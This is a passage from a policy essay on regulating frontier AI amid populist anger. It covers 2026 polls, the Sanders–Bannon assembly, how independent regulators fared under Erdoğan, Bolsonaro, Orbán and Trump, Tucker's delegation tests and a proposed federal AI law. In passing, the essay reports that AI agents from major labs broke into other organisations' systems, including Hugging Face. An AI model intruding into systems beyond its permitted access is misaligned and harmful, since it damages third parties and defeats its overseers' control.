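The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has tried to turn these complaints into a common programme. In January 2026 it gathered faith groups, unions, conservative media figures and progressive organisations in New Orleans to draft principles, which it published in March. On 15 September it held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other.

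Sanders and Bannon both attacked the billionaires who run AI companies. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders said a handful of the world's richest people had made nearly all the decisions about AI, and that Bannon accused company heads of wanting to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits. Sanders welcomed promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but considered them insufficient, comparing the companies to a driver heading for a cliff who needs to brake, not merely slow down. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day.

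They agreed much less about remedies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" China from American AI before turning to rules at home. Sanders also wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred executive action by the President. Bannon's approach would give more power to the office that ordered Anthropic to suspend its models in June.

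As Curi and Bloomberg's reporters describe them, neither speech attacked scientists. Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risks, which relied on what "many scientists believe". That fits Bertsou and Caramani's finding that populists can want expertise while despising those in charge. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s populism was different, because he was attacking what most experts told the public about vaccines. Some of the most alarming warnings about AI come from experts, so for now a populist can cite them.

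Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) goes further than either speaker towards an expert regulator. It calls for highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control to be reviewed before development and overseen by independent bodies with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". It also compares testing chatbots to testing drugs and opposes undue company influence over the rules. But it says decisions about AI's role in transforming work and society need democratic support, and rejects imposing them by "unilateral corporate or government decree". This combination of expert oversight and democratic consent is close to the division of labour that Majone recommended, although the declaration's signatories agreed only with the spirit of its principles.

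### The pace of AI and the midterms

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, though the size of the majority depends on the question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026.

| Pollster and date | Too fast, or should slow or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 64% | 54% |
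| CBS News/YouGov, September | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, October | 71% | 82% | 59% |

In polls about a week apart, Quinnipiac and CBS both asked what AI companies should do. Quinnipiac let people choose stopping or slowing down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30 per cent chose to stop. CBS included no such condition, and 12 per cent chose to stop. The condition probably explains much of the difference, since it makes a pause sound temporary and reasonable. If so, many people who support a pause want someone to check the models first, which is roughly what a licensing agency would do.

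A majority in the Fox poll was already uneasy in January, long before AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems that summer. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Anger at weak regulation therefore predates the September panic and is not confined to one party, although the party gap in the later polls is large enough that it could easily become entrenched.

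Politicians were slow to respond. In March, Nathan Sanders and Schneier complained in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) that few leaders were taking a strong stand. Hendrix, citing the Washington Post, noted that by September Democrats were attacking Trump's resistance to regulation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

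AI probably decided few votes. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to have swayed the results outside some local races and ballot measures. The same analysis found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety did well. That may impress politicians, but it is weak evidence of voters' motives, because when one party wins almost everywhere, a campaign group's record depends heavily on which party's candidates it supported. The Democratic victory made strict AI laws more likely mainly by changing who controls Congress, and Trump would still have to sign them.

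### Would a strict agency answer the anger?

Much of the evidence suggests that people are angry at companies and at governments that have failed to restrain them. In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9 per cent thought they were mainly to protect the public. People want testing, disclosure and a power to refuse. An agency that visibly used that power could give many of them what they want, and Beiser-McGrath and colleagues' theory implies that they would then support giving it more power.

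A strict safety agency would not reduce electricity bills or bring back jobs, and it would do little for people who complain that nobody asked them. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects to the whole project of building machines that replace people and writes that "No one voted for this". If an insulated board licensed such machines after careful testing, Lovely's objection would still stand, and it would also apply to the board, whose members would be unelected.

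Matthew Botvinick, a researcher at Yale and at Anthropic, fears that public anger over AI could bring to power people who would use the technology as an instrument of domination. In *Le populisme IA et la spirale hyperautoritaire* (2026), an essay in the French journal Le Grand Continent, he welcomes the public's new interest in AI safety and considers federal legislation urgent, because otherwise companies will compete by cutting corners. But he thinks much of the debate has become mere indignation at symbols such as data centres, or at company heads personally. He hears a common theme in the midterm campaign and in the speeches by Sanders and Bannon, that a few corrupt oligarchs have captured the government and are imposing their will on "real Americans". He thinks the debate over whether humans can control AI may distract voters from the need to restrain leaders who would govern with it.

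Botvinick writes in a personal capacity, but his employer, Anthropic, is one of the companies people are angry with and would benefit if that anger were directed elsewhere. His support for legislation is some evidence against bias, though Anthropic also favours some legislation. Polls contradict part of his description. Nine in ten Americans support independent review and published test results, which are the kind of focused demands he thinks are missing. Activists and candidates may be less focused in their demands than the public they speak for.

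He is more convincing about where the anger could lead. Voters who are furious with oligarchs may reward any politician who promises to punish the oligarchs, without asking how else that politician would use the power. Bannon's call for executive action shows how this could happen without anyone setting out to build an authoritarian state. A strict regulator might reduce the risk by giving people a lawful remedy, but one controlled by the President would also give a future President a useful weapon. Support for a strict regulator therefore doesn't settle who should control it.

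### What could turn the anger on the regulator

At present people can blame companies for dangerous models and the government for doing nothing. Once an agency starts approving models, it will share the blame for whatever they do. Suppose a careful agency approves 20 models a year, and each has only a 1 in 100 chance of causing a serious public incident. The chance of at least one such incident over five years is about 63 per cent, so the agency should expect to have to explain a failure early in its life. If an agency had cleared the OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, in July, many people would have asked why it had approved them.

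Ties to industry would make such a failure much harder to survive. A mistake can lead to demands for better tests if the public considers the officials honest, but it will look like a favour if they used to work for the developer. The left-wing Climate and Community Institute already accuses the federal government of letting AI investors shape policy through a revolving door between business and public office. But many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or used to, so an agency that refused to hire them would be less competent. Hiring them freely would confirm what critics already believe. Rules that keep staff away from decisions about former employers and delay their return to the industry would help, but would also make recruitment harder.

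Jobs may be the most difficult subject, because the agency could do everything right and still anger people. If it approved a model as safe and companies then used that model to replace thousands of office workers, the agency could correctly say that employment was outside its remit, but it would sound callous. It therefore needs elected politicians to publicly take responsibility for jobs, preferably before the first large wave of layoffs. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who expected AI to affect them personally had the strongest preference for safety. As more people come to expect that, an agency's approvals will attract more attention, including from people who had never heard of the agency.

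## Whether insulated agencies survive populist governments

Voters who turn against a regulator depend on politicians to close it or dismiss its members. Two reviews seem to disagree about how unelected bodies fare. Thatcher and colleagues (2022) found that elected officials often attacked these bodies but rarely took back their powers for long. In *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025) described independent regulators as under severe stress and short of public support.

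### Two findings about survival

Thatcher and colleagues drew on six sets of case studies: regional human rights courts, national regulators in Europe, Latin American central banks, the European Central Bank, the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. All these bodies had made fiercely disputed decisions, so governments seemed especially likely to take powers back from them.

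Some governments in Europe's five largest countries moved certain powers from regulators to ministries, especially powers over prices, to avoid unpopular increases or protect domestic companies. They did not abolish any regulator outright, though they merged some into new agencies, usually with wider powers. They later restored many of the powers they had taken away. Several Latin American governments ordered their central banks to finance budget deficits, while many others made their central banks more independent.

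Yesilkagit and colleagues review existing research and propose questions for future work, because few scholars have studied what happens to regulators under populists. They argue that governments justified independent regulators to investors and officials but never won over the wider public, so many regulators have no visible supporters to defend them. They think courts and central banks are better placed.

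The difference comes partly from when the studies were published and which cases they cover. The 2025 paper appeared weeks after Trump extended White House review to agencies that had been exempt, and its examples include Hungary, Poland, Turkey and Brazil. Yesilkagit and colleagues also object that the earlier studies mostly concerned international bodies and contained little about populists, which is a fair criticism of four of the six sets.

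Differing definitions explain more of the disagreement. Thatcher and colleagues count only formal changes as de-delegation, so their measure excludes cases where a president uses an existing power to fill a board with friends. They call this "de facto de-delegation" and suggest that politicians often choose it because it is easier than changing the law. Both papers can be right, because an agency can lose its independence while its statute stays the same.

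A gain in powers also does not always mean that an agency is secure. Thatcher and colleagues observe that unelected bodies attracted more attacks as their roles expanded. Neither paper anticipated anything like *Trump v. Slaughter*, which tightened the President's control over most American agencies without a vote in Congress.

### How governments take over an agency

Populist governments can usually take control of an insulated agency fastest by replacing its leaders. Turkey's central bank law promised the bank autonomy in setting interest rates, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors in less than two years. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, in March 2021, two days after the bank raised its main rate to 19 per cent. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent on the next trading day. Under Ağbal's successor, the bank cut rates while prices were rising, and official inflation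 passed 85 per cent in October 2022. Erdoğan changed course only after winning re-election in 2023, when he appointed officials who eventually raised the rate to 50 per cent.

A government can also weaken an agency by cutting its budget without replacing its leaders. In April 2021 President Jair Bolsonaro told a climate summit that Brazil would double its spending on environmental enforcement. The next day he approved a budget that cut the environment ministry's funds by 24 per cent from the previous year. Ibama, the ministry's enforcement agency, kept its legal powers but was short of inspectors. In the year to July 2021 people cleared about 13,000 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon, the most in fifteen years. The budget was only one cause, since Bolsonaro had also allied himself with agribusiness and weakened the system of fines. By 2024, under his successor, the annual loss had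 fallen by about half. An agency can recover fairly quickly once a new government restores its funding, although the forest cleared in the meantime takes longer to grow back.

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary could not easily dismiss András Jóri, the data protection commissioner, whose term ran until 2014. Instead, it used legislation to abolish his office at the end of 2011 and create a new authority with a different head. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but Jóri did not get his job back. The judges reasoned that a regulator who fears losing office early may start obeying the government.

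In March 2016 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down a law that would have hampered its work. The Law and Justice government defied the Tribunal by refusing to print the ruling in the official journal, and a ruling has no legal effect until it is published. By the end of the year the Tribunal president's term had expired and a judge acceptable to the government had replaced him, so the government could rely on appointments instead of defiance. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but the change of government has not restored the Tribunal's authority. The new government regards the Tribunal as unlawfully composed and has also refused to publish its rulings.

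### Populists and central banks

Central banks provide the best statistical evidence on how populists treat independent bodies. In *Populism and de Facto Central Bank Independence* (2023), Michael Gavin and Mark Manger used machine learning to classify more than 9,000 analyst reports by whether they described political pressure on a central bank. Populist leaders were more likely than others to apply public pressure, unless financial markets restrained them. They were also more likely to get concessions on interest rates.

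Gavin and Manger explain this as bargaining. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a government would gain 4 from lower interest rates but lose 1 by forcing the bank to cut them, because investors would demand more to lend. The bank can see that the government would force the cut, so it cuts rates itself and keeps its legal independence. If the government would lose 6 instead, its threat to force a cut is not credible, and the bank can ignore it. An index based on central bank laws would give the bank the same score in both cases.

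Many of the studies that credit independence with lower inflation use such indexes. Analysts' reports are a better guide to practice, but they mainly record pressure that somebody noticed. A governor who gives way after a private phone call may look independent in both kinds of data.

Populists are sometimes willing to give up control of interest rates. Bolsonaro, who cut funding for the environmental agency Ibama, signed a law in February 2021 that gave Brazil's central bank formal independence. His left-wing successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spent much of 2023 attacking the bank's governor, a Bolsonaro appointee, for keeping rates at 13.75 per cent. Lula had to wait until the end of 2024 to replace him, and his own appointee raised rates to 15 per cent the following year. Investors had welcomed the bank's independence, but few had much to gain from a well-funded Ibama.

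Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra, in *Populism and Central Bank Independence* (2018), partly attribute populist attacks to the growth of central banks' responsibilities. The consensus for independence had formed around the narrow task of keeping prices stable, but central banks took on much more after 2008. They therefore want stronger accountability, including having judges review whether a bank has stayed within its mandate.

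*Populism, Economic Policies and Central Banking* (Gnan and Masciandaro, 2020) reports that Goodhart and Lastra define an economic populist as someone who wants to restrict the movement of people, capital and goods between countries. Such a politician need not favour easy money. Gnan and Masciandaro also cite an argument that the pursuit of national self-reliance encouraged the populist governments of Poland and Hungary to limit public borrowing, so that they would depend less on foreign capital. A government that depends less on foreign capital also has less to fear from foreign investors, so the restraint that Gavin and Manger identified may be weakest against the populists who borrow least.

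### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

Trump publicly attacked Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, for not lowering interest rates. On 21 April 2025 he called Powell "a major loser". American shares fell by more than 2 per cent that day and the dollar reached a three-year low. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. Investors were also worried about Trump's new tariffs, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall had to do with the central bank.

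In August Trump moved against Lisa Cook, one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors, whose term runs until 2038. The head of the federal housing finance agency posted a letter online accusing her of having committed mortgage fraud before she joined the board, which she denies. Within days Trump announced that he had fired her. Markets barely reacted this time, and shares rose slightly the next day. Investors may have expected the courts to stop him, in which case the markets added little restraint beyond what the courts were expected to provide.

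The courts kept Cook in office. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) rests on the narrow ground that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Chief Justice Roberts also explained that if any alleged misstep were enough to dismiss a governor, that knowledge would weigh on every governor when they voted. Justice Clarence Thomas objected, in a dissent quoted by the National Constitution Center, that the statute does not mention notice or a hearing.

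Meanwhile, the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of Powell over his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the Federal Reserve's buildings. Powell called it a pretext for forcing interest rates down. A federal judge, James Boasberg, agreed and quashed two grand jury subpoenas, according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell* (2026).

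Congress as a whole did little, but one senator had a lot of leverage. Powell's term as chairman was due to end in May 2026, and Trump had nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed him. Republicans held the Senate Banking Committee by 13 seats to 11, so a single defection could block the nomination, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, refused to support Warsh until the department dropped the investigation. He told an interviewer that some prosecutors had seen it as a way to make Powell leave early, Fortune (2026) reported. The department dropped the investigation on 24 April. The full Senate confirmed Warsh by 54 votes to 45 on 13 May, with one Democrat in favour, according to Zahn (2026).

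Tillis was not running for re-election, so Trump could not threaten him with a primary challenger. If no Republican on the committee had been retiring, it might well have let the investigation continue.

DW reported that Warsh had promised to act independently, and on 16 September the rate-setting committee he chairs voted unanimously to raise interest rates. Seven governors and five regional bank presidents vote on that committee, so replacing one or two governors does not give a US president control of it.

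Trump tried again to remove Cook three weeks later. A footnote in the June ruling had left him free to do so if she received proper notice and a chance to respond. He set up a committee of inquiry and called her to a closed hearing at the White House in early November (Rugaber, 2026, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*). The committee's three members are his chief economic adviser, the head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, whom he appointed, and his choice for labour secretary. The hearing was postponed to December, and on 17 November Cook refused to attend. Her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, 2026, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*). The committee can still recommend her dismissal, and the courts would then probably have to decide whether the allegations amount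 to cause, a question the Supreme Court left open.

So far the Federal Reserve has kept control of interest rates, even though the President badly wanted it. But Cook won her case by only one vote, and the pressure on Powell ended because of one retiring senator. The conflict has also been hard on the people involved. Anyone considering a seat on the board now knows that a vote the President dislikes may lead to years of litigation over an old mortgage form.

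### What would protect an AI agency in its first years

The bodies that survived had supporters, reputations, treaties or investors on their side. An AI agency would start with little of this.

An AI agency's natural supporters would be scientists, safety campaigners and a public that favours testing but seldom thinks about regulators. Companies are better organised, but Yesilkagit and colleagues found that businesses respond to populists in different ways. German business associations campaigned against right-wing populism because they feared protectionism, while agribusiness in Brazil gained from Bolsonaro's deregulation. AI developers could split in a similar way, since those out of favour with the government would have more reason to want an independent regulator than those in favour.

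Whether developers want the agency funded could depend on its legal powers. If the law lets developers release a model unless the agency blocks it, roughly as in the revised FRONTIER Act, a hostile government could free the industry from oversight by cutting the agency's budget or leaving its seats empty. If developers need approval before release, as under the MONITOR Act, an agency without staff cannot approve anything, so the companies themselves would lobby to have it funded. A government could still appoint people who approve everything, but requiring approval would make Bolsonaro's method much less attractive.

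Agencies take years to earn a reputation, and recent events at the US health agencies show that even a long-established one may not protect them. A new agency could gain some credibility by working with foreign counterparts. Yesilkagit and colleagues cite evidence that national regulators in European networks gained more freedom from their own governments, partly because cooperation gave them expertise and outside backing. They also describe Brazilian officials who used international contacts to resist pressure from Bolsonaro. AI testing bodies in several countries could support each other similarly, but a government can order its own body to stop cooperating.

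Treaties offer firmer protection because one country cannot rewrite them alone. According to Thatcher and colleagues, EU law and the European Commission restricted or reversed several attempts to weaken national regulators. No treaty yet requires a country to keep an independent regulator for frontier AI. One country can also disable a treaty body if it can block appointments. Cutting the powers of the WTO's appeals body would have required all members to agree, so the United States blocked new judges instead. By December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new appeals.

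Investors may be an AI agency's least useful allies. When a president presses a central bank to cut rates, lenders who fear inflation can demand higher interest on government debt within hours. A president who pressed an AI agency to approve a risky model would probably raise the developer's value, because shareholders would collect the profits while other people bore most of the risk. Investors might punish arbitrary orders against a company, like the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, but they would tend to reward leniency. The restraint that Gavin and Manger found would therefore be missing when a president pushed for leniency, which is what most worries supporters of an AI agency.

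### Does insulation fail when it is needed?

A sceptic could argue that legal protection restrains only moderate politicians, who would have left the agency alone anyway, and fails once a determined leader wants control. The Second Bank of the United States is an example. Private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, so no president could control it. In 1832 Congress voted to extend its charter, which was due to expire in 1836. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the bill, refusing to "make the rich richer and the potent more powerful", and easily won re-election. Roberts writes in *Trump v. Cook* that the bank's independence proved its downfall.

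This case of populist backlash against an insulated body is as clear as any in American history. But Jackson had an advantage that most opponents of an agency lack, because the bank's charter was about to expire and he only had to stop Congress from renewing it. If the charter had been permanent, he would have needed Congress to abolish the bank, when it had just voted to keep it. Joseph Hoefer's proposal to make a compulsory AI scheme expire every five years would give each president the same opportunity.

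Hungary and Turkey also fit the sceptic's argument. Orbán's party had two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite the constitution, and no legislature or court could stop Erdoğan from replacing central bank governors. The Federal Reserve is a counterexample, because it raised rates despite a determined Trump whose party controlled both houses of Congress. An agency's survival seems to depend less on how its protection is worded than on whether courts and legislators outside the leader's control will enforce it.

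The known cases probably also make insulation look weaker than it is, because they leave out presidents who considered dismissing a regulator but dropped the idea after reading the statute.

Even when protection eventually fails, it can delay political control of an agency. Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook was still in office more than a year after Trump said he had fired her. One seat on the Federal Reserve's seven-member board normally opens every two years. A president who could fill only those seats would need two full terms to appoint a majority, and voters could vote him out halfway through.

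Delaying a government's attempt to overrule an agency helps less in AI, where a mistaken release may be permanent. It helps only if the agency's refusal to allow the release stays in force while the dispute continues.

A new agency also lacks the mix of appointees that protects an old one. Unless the law divides the appointments, the government in office when the agency opens will choose the whole first board, and any protection from removal will make it harder for later governments to replace those members. If that first government were hostile to strict oversight, insulation would make the damage harder to repair.

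## How expert judgement and public control can be combined

Insulation can entrench a bad board as easily as a good one, so a legislature has to decide when to insulate an agency and what to settle before doing so. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has proposed detailed tests for this. He starts from the fact that voters angry about a policy failure can dismiss the government and still believe in the system of government. They cannot dismiss an independent agency, so its failures may slowly damage trust in the system itself unless people understand why it has its powers.

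### Tucker's principles for delegation

*Unelected Power* (Tucker, 2018) sets three conditions for handing a task to a fully insulated body. The public must broadly agree on the aim. Politicians must have trouble making believable promises about it. The work must not involve big choices about basic values or who gains and loses.

In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker argues that expertise alone does not justify insulating an agency from politics, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. The fact that politicians break promises is not enough either, because they do so in every field, and a legislature could use that reason to delegate almost everything.

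If a task passes, the legislature must hold a public debate and set a clear objective that outsiders can monitor. Officials who care about their professional reputation can then be judged against that objective. A precise objective also limits how far a president can change policy by appointing sympathetic people. The agency should decide by committee, with one vote per member, and publish the principles it will follow when it uses its discretion. It should restrict people's freedom no more than its aim requires. In an article for the Cato Institute, Tucker adds that the agency answers to the legislature for how well it performs, while legislators answer to voters for having created it.

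Frontier AI meets the condition of public agreement for only a narrow range of dangers. Hardly anyone wants a model that helps people make biological weapons, but Americans disagree about how fast AI should advance and how it should affect jobs. Tucker draws a similar contrast between financial stability, which nobody opposes, and environmental policy, where people want different things.

The condition about promises partly holds. A government may well give way once a developer has finished a valuable model, but mainly when the expected harm is moderate. So far, the US executive has been more erratic than lenient. The condition about values holds only if a statute has already set the limit on risk, since the agency would otherwise have to choose that limit itself.

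Tucker's requirements for the design of an agency are also mostly unmet:

| Requirement | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|
| Clear objective that outsiders can monitor | Missing: no federal law sets a risk limit, and experts dispute the tests |
| Published principles for using discretion | Missing: by mid-October the government had not published its review framework |
| Decisions by committee vote | Easy to arrange, but the main bills rely on the Commerce Department |
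| Restrictions no wider than necessary | Achievable, since rules can cover only the largest developers |
| Emergency powers agreed in advance | Proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act |

The objective is the hardest of these to supply. Tucker sees the same difficulty in bank supervision, where supervisors insist they cannot publish the condition of an individual bank, so nobody can judge their work until a bank fails. He calls this a "trust us" regime, and an AI regulator that kept its test results secret would be running one too. For banks, he wants elected politicians to approve how severe a shock the system must withstand. The AI equivalent would be a legal limit on how much a model may help an attacker in a specified test. Tucker doubts that Congress would set such objectives, because its members benefit from writing vague mandates and letting agencies take the blame.

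Under Tucker's principles, an insulated body could test models against legal limits for a few extreme dangers, but politicians should keep control of the pace of AI and its effects on work. Legislatures also have several ways to keep some control over the decisions they delegate.

### Overrides that leave a record

The German override that Majone cited lets the economy minister permit a merger that the Federal Cartel Office has blocked, but only for reasons other than competition, such as jobs or energy supply. The minister generally has to accept the Office's finding that the merger harms competition. He must also obtain an opinion from the independent Monopolies Commission and hold a public hearing. The law gives him four months to decide but sets no penalty for missing the deadline. In the OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016), the German government says the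 procedure also protects the Office, because companies put political pressure on the minister instead.

By 2016 the Office had reviewed about 45,000 mergers and blocked about 200. Companies had applied for a ministerial permit in 22 cases, and ministers had granted nine, six of them only in part or with conditions. Another seven applicants withdrew after the Monopolies Commission opposed their applications, which suggests that a published expert opinion can stop a weak case even if it isn't binding.

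*Energieversorgungssicherheit als Gemeinwohl* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2023) reports that very few of the mergers that ministers permitted produced the promised public benefits. In 2002 the ministry let the energy company E.ON take over the gas company Ruhrgas to secure Germany's energy supply, although the Monopolies Commission had found no public benefit. Budzinski and Stöhr conclude that the supply was probably never in danger and that the merger made Germany more dependent on Russian gas. *Die Ministererlaubnis als Element der deutschen Wettbewerbsordnung* (Budzinski and Stöhr, 2018) reports that since 2017 ministers have had to give reasons for departing from the Commission's advice. It also describes concerns about lobbying and bias in several cases.

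Andreas Mundt, who heads the Cartel Office, said in 2025 that the override had failed to achieve its aims (Crofts (2025), in *Ministerial override on mergers has failed, Germany’s Mundt says*). He has an obvious interest, since ministers use it to set aside his agency's decisions. But the Office has kept its power to block mergers for half a century, so the override may have protected the agency while producing bad decisions.

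Australia's government can overrule its central bank on interest rates, but it never has. To do so, it would have to give both houses of parliament the order, along with its own and the bank's accounts of the disagreement. When the Parliament of Australia considered abolishing the power, it noted that an independent review had recommended doing so, arguing that inflation had been higher in countries where governments intervened.

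Several witnesses defended the override. Richard Denniss, who runs the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued that without a formal procedure senior politicians might pressure the board in private, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Richard Nixon's treatment of the Federal Reserve supports his argument, since Nixon had no legal override and reportedly got his way through private contacts. In November 2024 the government kept the power as part of a deal with the Greens, AAP reported. Because nobody has used it, it is hard to judge whether it has encouraged compromise or made no difference.

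### Statutory goals and legislative hearings

A law can set an agency's goals but leave open the hardest choice, which is how to weigh them against each other. Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* requires the central bank's board to pursue price stability and full employment, but does not rank them. The Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare organisation, had wanted the board to give them equal weight and explain how it balanced them. A numerical target leaves less room for interpretation, which may be why, in rich countries, explicit inflation targets seem to have lowered inflation more than central bank independence did.

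Guaranteed hearings let legislators check whether an agency is pursuing its goal. US law requires the Federal Reserve's chair to testify to committees of both houses twice a year. The chair has to defend the bank's decisions in public, but it is difficult to show that the hearings have changed any of them. A hostile government can also use hearings against an agency, as the Justice Department's investigation of Jerome Powell over his testimony to Congress shows. Tucker points out that hearings work only if legislators understand the system they created well enough to ask good questions.

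### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces a legislature to reconsider an agency's powers, but it can also end an agency that has done its job. In 1978 Congress created what became the office of independent counsel to investigate senior officials. The attorney general could dismiss a counsel only for good cause, but Congress had to renew the law every five years. Republicans came to resent the Iran-Contra investigation, and Democrats the investigation of Bill Clinton. In 1999 Congress let the law lapse, which ended the office without a vote to abolish it.

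The law that lets the FDA charge drug companies fees also expires every five years, but Congress has renewed it each time since 1992, often changing other drug laws in the process. It has probably kept renewing the law because drug companies would face slower approvals if the fees stopped. An expiry date is therefore safer when the regulated companies would lose something if the law lapsed. AI developers might gain from a lapse, unless they also lost a benefit such as protection from overlapping state rules.

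### Reserved seats and citizens' assemblies

Some agencies reserve seats for people their decisions affect. The European Medicines Agency's management board includes two representatives of patients' organisations, one of doctors and one of vets, alongside a member from each EU country. These four representatives are too few to win a vote on their own, and there is little evidence on whether they have changed the board's decisions. During the debate on Australia's central bank, the former governor Bernie Fraser warned against leaving interest rates to "a committee of supernerds". The Australian Council of Social Service wanted the bank's board to include the perspectives of people on the margins of the labour market, but not through delegates for an interest group.

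Choosing which groups get seats on an AI board would be a political decision, because a dangerous model could harm anyone. Nguyen and colleagues want seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and warn of "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses its public focus.

A citizens' assembly is made up of ordinary people selected at random, which avoids having to choose among organised groups. Members hear from experts, discuss a question for days or months, and make a recommendation. South Australia used this method for a decision about acceptable risk in 2016, after a royal commission recommended that the state consider storing other countries' nuclear waste. The government put the question to a jury of more than 300 citizens, and two-thirds opposed storing the waste under any circumstances. Many distrusted the government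 and the economic forecasts, or objected that Aboriginal communities had not consented. The opposition party then withdrew its support, and the plan was abandoned. An assembly asked to set a limit for AI might also distrust whoever would enforce it.

Assemblies can also be permanent advisers to an expert body. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which judges which treatments England's health service should pay for, had a Citizens Council of 30 people to advise it on value judgements. In 2006 most members favoured spending more than usual to rescue people in immediate danger of death, but the institute did not adopt this rule. An assembly on AI should probably report to the legislature, which would have to vote on its recommendation. That would also partly answer Cristina Lafont's objection that an assembly with the final say makes everyone else defer to it blindly.

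### Americans for Responsible Innovation's blueprint

Several of these devices appear in ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation. It covers developers that have trained a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or started to, and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Congress would list five areas of danger:

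- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of human control.

A federal regulator would set minimum safety standards in each area, and government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices. The rules would also apply to models that developers use only internally. Private auditors could take over some of the work later, but only the government could judge whether a developer's safety plan was adequate.

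In an emergency, named senior officials could halt a model at once. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to do so. The order would also lapse if the court failed to rule within a fixed period. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have stopped Anthropic's models on a Friday evening in June, but it would have had to start defending its evidence to a judge by Monday.

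The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, would first review each part. A law passed in 2027 would expire in 2036, a presidential election year, when Congress might struggle to agree. A president who disliked the law could veto its renewal, as Andrew Jackson did with the Second Bank.

ARI relies on rules and courts rather than protection from dismissal, so *Trump v. Slaughter* is not much of an obstacle. The regulator could add areas of danger but not remove any, and new standards could not set a smaller margin of safety than the old ones. This would stop a hostile government from openly weakening the rules, though it could still underfund the examiners. The plan also falls short of Tucker's main requirement, because Congress would name the dangers but the regulator would decide how much protection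 was enough.

### Technical expertise for Congress

Legislators need technical help to set a limit on risk or question a regulator about it. From 1972 to 1995 the US Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports under a board of legislators balanced between the parties. Republicans then cut its funding as part of a drive for smaller government. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that the office cost $22 million a year when it closed, about $45 million in today's money, and that one expert thinks a modern version would need closer to $100 million. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025. Germany's parliament kept its equivalent office and had a study of generative AI within six months of ChatGPT's launch.

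Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for restoring the Office of Technology Assessment or creating a modern equivalent, because laws that depend on a cooperative executive fail when the government changes. Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* notes that the law that created the office is still in force, so Congress would only have to fund it. A cheaper option is to strengthen the GAO's science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026*, a draft bill from a congressional commission on biotechnology, would authorise the team in law for ten years, provide $13.4 million a year, and require a report on its effectiveness before the authorisation expired.

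Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, calls for a faster start in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026). She proposes a bipartisan commission of legislators, former officials, developers and independent experts that would report within six months. The commission could help Congress choose a risk limit but, unlike a permanent office, could not test each new model.

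*Slaughter* left room for independent bodies that serve Congress. Such an office would qualify, but only as an adviser, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

### One release decision from start to finish

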